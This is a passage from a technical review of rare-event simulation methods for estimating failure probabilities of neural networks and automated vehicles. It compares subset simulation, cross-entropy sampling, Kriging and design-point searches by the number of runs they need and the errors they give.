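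Cross-entropy sampling needs no adversarial attack, but it has to estimate the centre of its sampling distribution from random runs. With 100 failing images of 784 inputs each, noise in their average alone displaces the centre by about √(784/100) = 2.8 standard deviations. For a flat boundary, that multiplies the number of runs needed by roughly 2,500. Reducing the displacement to 0.5 would take more than 3,100 failing images. An attack gets the direction from a gradient instead, which is a strong reason to use attacks on image networks.

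Curved boundaries and attacks that miss the nearest point are more likely causes of the limit at ImageNet scale than the number of inputs alone, because sampling around a correct design point takes the same number of runs in any dimension if the boundary is flat. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also stresses the difficulty of applying traditional reliability methods to such high-dimensional data.

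In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) had already applied a method to larger networks with few calls. They used importance splitting, which, like subset simulation, approaches failure in stages. They addressed an easier question, whether the failure probability lies below a critical level, and proved guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

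The French technology company Thales has since made the comparison easier to repeat with its open-source package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024). The package runs crude Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling on the same network, and an adversarial attack can supply the design point for both FORM and importance sampling. Users can repeat each estimate to measure its variance. The FORM estimates vary only if the search ends at different design points, so their variance can be zero even when FORM's flat approximation of the failure boundary is badly wrong.

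*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) defines a risk measure that relates an adversarial example to random perturbations of the same size, and uses it to test how well attacks measure robustness to noise.

### Subset simulation and injury risk

Among the driving studies, Gyllenhammar and colleagues provide the most informative check. They fitted a distribution with 15 inputs to 12,443 recorded cut-ins and used the part of it that produced the most collisions. They used published risk curves to convert the impact speed of each simulated crash into the probability of an injury that is at least serious and of one that is at least critical. Each estimate used 90,000 or 100,000 runs, and they repeated the procedure 36 times. Their crude Monte Carlo reference used 193 million runs.

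| Injury | Subset simulation, average | Standard deviation between repeats | Crude Monte Carlo | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |

The repeats differ from each other by only about 12%, but their average is three to four times too high. Error in the reference is too small to explain this discrepancy. Each run contributes an injury probability between 0 and 1, so the reference's relative error is at most 3% for serious injuries and 10% for critical ones.

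Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the risk curves may be responsible. Subset simulation explores very fast impacts, whereas the reference contains no run with a critical-injury probability of 40% or more. But the reference's 193 million runs would very probably have included such a run if the true rate were above 1.6 in 100 million. At that rate, even if every such run caused a critical injury, they would add only about 3% to the reference estimate.

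The weighting of the stages may explain part of the difference. The published formula assumes that every stage keeps 10% of its runs, but the first stage kept only 5% because few of the initial runs gave a meaningful brake threat number. If the calculation used the formula unchanged, every later stage would count twice as much as it should. This doubling would still leave a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 unexplained.

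The study describes the result as comparable to Monte Carlo with more than three orders of magnitude fewer runs. But this compares the number of runs needed for an estimate three times too high with the number needed for one accurate to a few per cent. With the same number of runs, about 96,000, crude Monte Carlo would have a root-mean-square error of at most 125% for serious injuries, while subset simulation's was about 220%. The 125% figure makes crude Monte Carlo look better than it is, since many batches of that size would contain too few severe crashes and greatly underestimate the risk. Subset simulation overestimated the risk every time, which is the safer error, and it also produced thousands of severe crashes to study.

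Some of those crashes revealed a flaw in the input distribution. A cut-in should start in the neighbouring lane, but the fitted distribution also allows vehicles to start almost directly ahead of the car, and subset simulation concentrated on such cases when searching for severe crashes. Part of the estimated risk therefore comes from situations that are not cut-ins. This does not explain the discrepancy, because both methods sampled the same distribution. A design-point search could also lead to such cases.

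### Optimistic optimisation in a braking scenario

The German Aerospace Center's method, which divides the input space into ever finer cells around the most critical runs, has been compared with a precise reference only on a test function. Henning-Günther and colleagues used a function with two inputs and several peaks, and computed three reference failure probabilities, from 2.3% down to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, with 100 million samples. The rarest failure occurred more than 9,000 times, so the reference is accurate to about 1%. Over 1,000 repeats of 10,000 samples each, their method had a lower average error than crude Monte Carlo at all three probabilities and reduced the variance by up to two orders of magnitude.

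In the driving simulator SILAB, a car with adaptive cruise control follows a lead vehicle at a time headway of 1.5 s when the lead vehicle suddenly brakes. The two inputs, the lead vehicle's speeds before and after braking, vary uniformly. A run counts as a failure if the gap falls more than 12.75 m short of its target, whether or not the cars collide. Each estimate used 1,000 runs, including 150 for the search, and the team repeated the estimate 40 times.

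All 40 repeats of 1,000 runs produced critical runs, while most crude Monte Carlo batches of the same size produced none. One repeat gave a 95% confidence interval from 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a relative error of about 27%. If the interval is right, crude Monte Carlo would need about 210,000 runs to match that error, or about 200 times as many. The crude runs can hardly confirm the interval, because 40 batches would together contain only two or three critical events on average.

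A harder version also varied the headway at which braking starts and the maximum deceleration. Over 20 repeats, the method's median variance was well below that of crude Monte Carlo, but its mean variance was higher because of one extreme repeat. Such outliers are possible because a large cell can receive few draws, which gives each critical run in it a large weight. For example, if a coarse cell covers an eighth of the input space but receives only one in 150 draws, a critical run in it has a weight of about 19. Among 850 draws, that single run raises the estimated probability by about 2 percentage points.

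The search does not use the failure threshold, whereas a design point changes with it. An analyst who later changes the threshold can therefore recalculate the probability from the search's existing runs.

### Cross-entropy and Kriging on driving tasks

Zhao and colleagues applied cross-entropy sampling to lane changes in 2016. According to *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models*, their importance sampling gave the same test results with fewer scenarios. On other tasks, however, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution missed one of two failure regions in Deep-PrAE's first test and sampled the pendulum falling in only one direction.

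Kriging fits a Gaussian process to the simulator's output, giving a prediction and its standard deviation at every input. An adaptive version uses both to choose the next simulator run, commonly where the predicted limit-state value is the fewest standard deviations from zero. Runs therefore accumulate near the failure boundary, where predicting the wrong sign would change the estimated probability. Once the boundary is clear enough, the analyst samples the fitted model millions of times.

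*Collision-Avoidance Reliability Analysis of Automated Vehicle Based on Adaptive Surrogate Modeling* (2019) applied this to a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking as it approaches an obstacle. It fitted the traffic conditions, including the correlations between them, to data from Safety Pilot, a large US programme that recorded real driving. The abstract calls the method effective and accurate but does not report the number of runs or the error against Monte Carlo.

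Kriging can also work when the system returns only pass or fail. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian process to pass/fail results and converted its output into a probability of failure at each input. They alternated between running the system in unexplored areas, on the predicted failure boundary and in likely failure regions. In one test, they varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway for a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images.

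Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates than other methods with orders of magnitude fewer runs, and say the method is supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The final probability comes from sampling the fitted model, so any error in the model's boundary remains in the estimate. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting twice as many runs takes eight times as long.

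### When a design-point search saves runs

These studies used different systems, inputs and definitions of failure, so the methods cannot be ranked by the gains they found. The table below compares the methods on a single problem, the braking car. The second column is for the original example, and the third is for an average gap of 67.3 m instead of 60 m, which lowers the crash probability to one in a billion.

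| Method | Runs for a 10% error, p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Runs for a 10% error, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 58 million | 100 billion |
| Subset simulation | at least 30,000 | at least 73,000 |
| Cross-entropy, 1,000 runs per round | about 4,500 | about 4,700 |
| Design-point search, then sampling | about 530 | about 690 |

The figures for subset simulation are too low because they assume that the runs within each stage are independent, when each new run is a small change to an earlier one. Cross-entropy sampling takes four rounds in both cases to move its centre to the boundary. The gradient search reaches the boundary in one step and takes six runs with finite differences, including those for a second gradient to confirm the result. FORM alone would need only those six runs, because this boundary is flat.

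This problem suits a design-point search well because it has two inputs, a smooth limit-state function and one failure region. The search's advantage over subset simulation grows as failures become rarer, since each tenfold drop in failure probability adds a stage to subset simulation and requires more runs in all the other stages. With 15 inputs, a finite-difference gradient would still take only 16 runs.

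In the wet-road version, an analyst who overlooks the road surface and samples only around the dry design point needs about 900,000 runs, nearly three times as many as crude Monte Carlo. Subset simulation ranks the runs by the distance to spare and needs no slope. Wet roads make up 1% of its first batch, 9% of the runs it keeps from that batch, 56% after the next selection and 98% after the third. It would reach a 10% error with about 12,000 runs, or somewhat more because the runs are correlated, even if the analyst didn't know that wet roads matter. An analyst who searches each road surface separately needs only about 2,200 runs for the sampling.

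A population of runs can also follow several failure regions at once. In one of Gyllenhammar and colleagues' repeats, the severe crashes at the seventh stage fell into three distinct groups, whereas a single gradient search would have ended at one point. But a population can lose a region by chance. If 0.1% of the runs in an early stage lead towards a region, and the method keeps 1,000 runs from that stage, it has a 37% chance of keeping none that lead there.

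Dividing the input space into cells also works without gradients, but it needs many more runs as inputs are added. Halving the range of every input once gives 4 cells with two inputs, 16 with four and 32,768 with fifteen. A search with 150 runs can cover the first two cases, but with fifteen inputs it would leave most of the space in large cells, where one unexpected failure can dominate the estimate.
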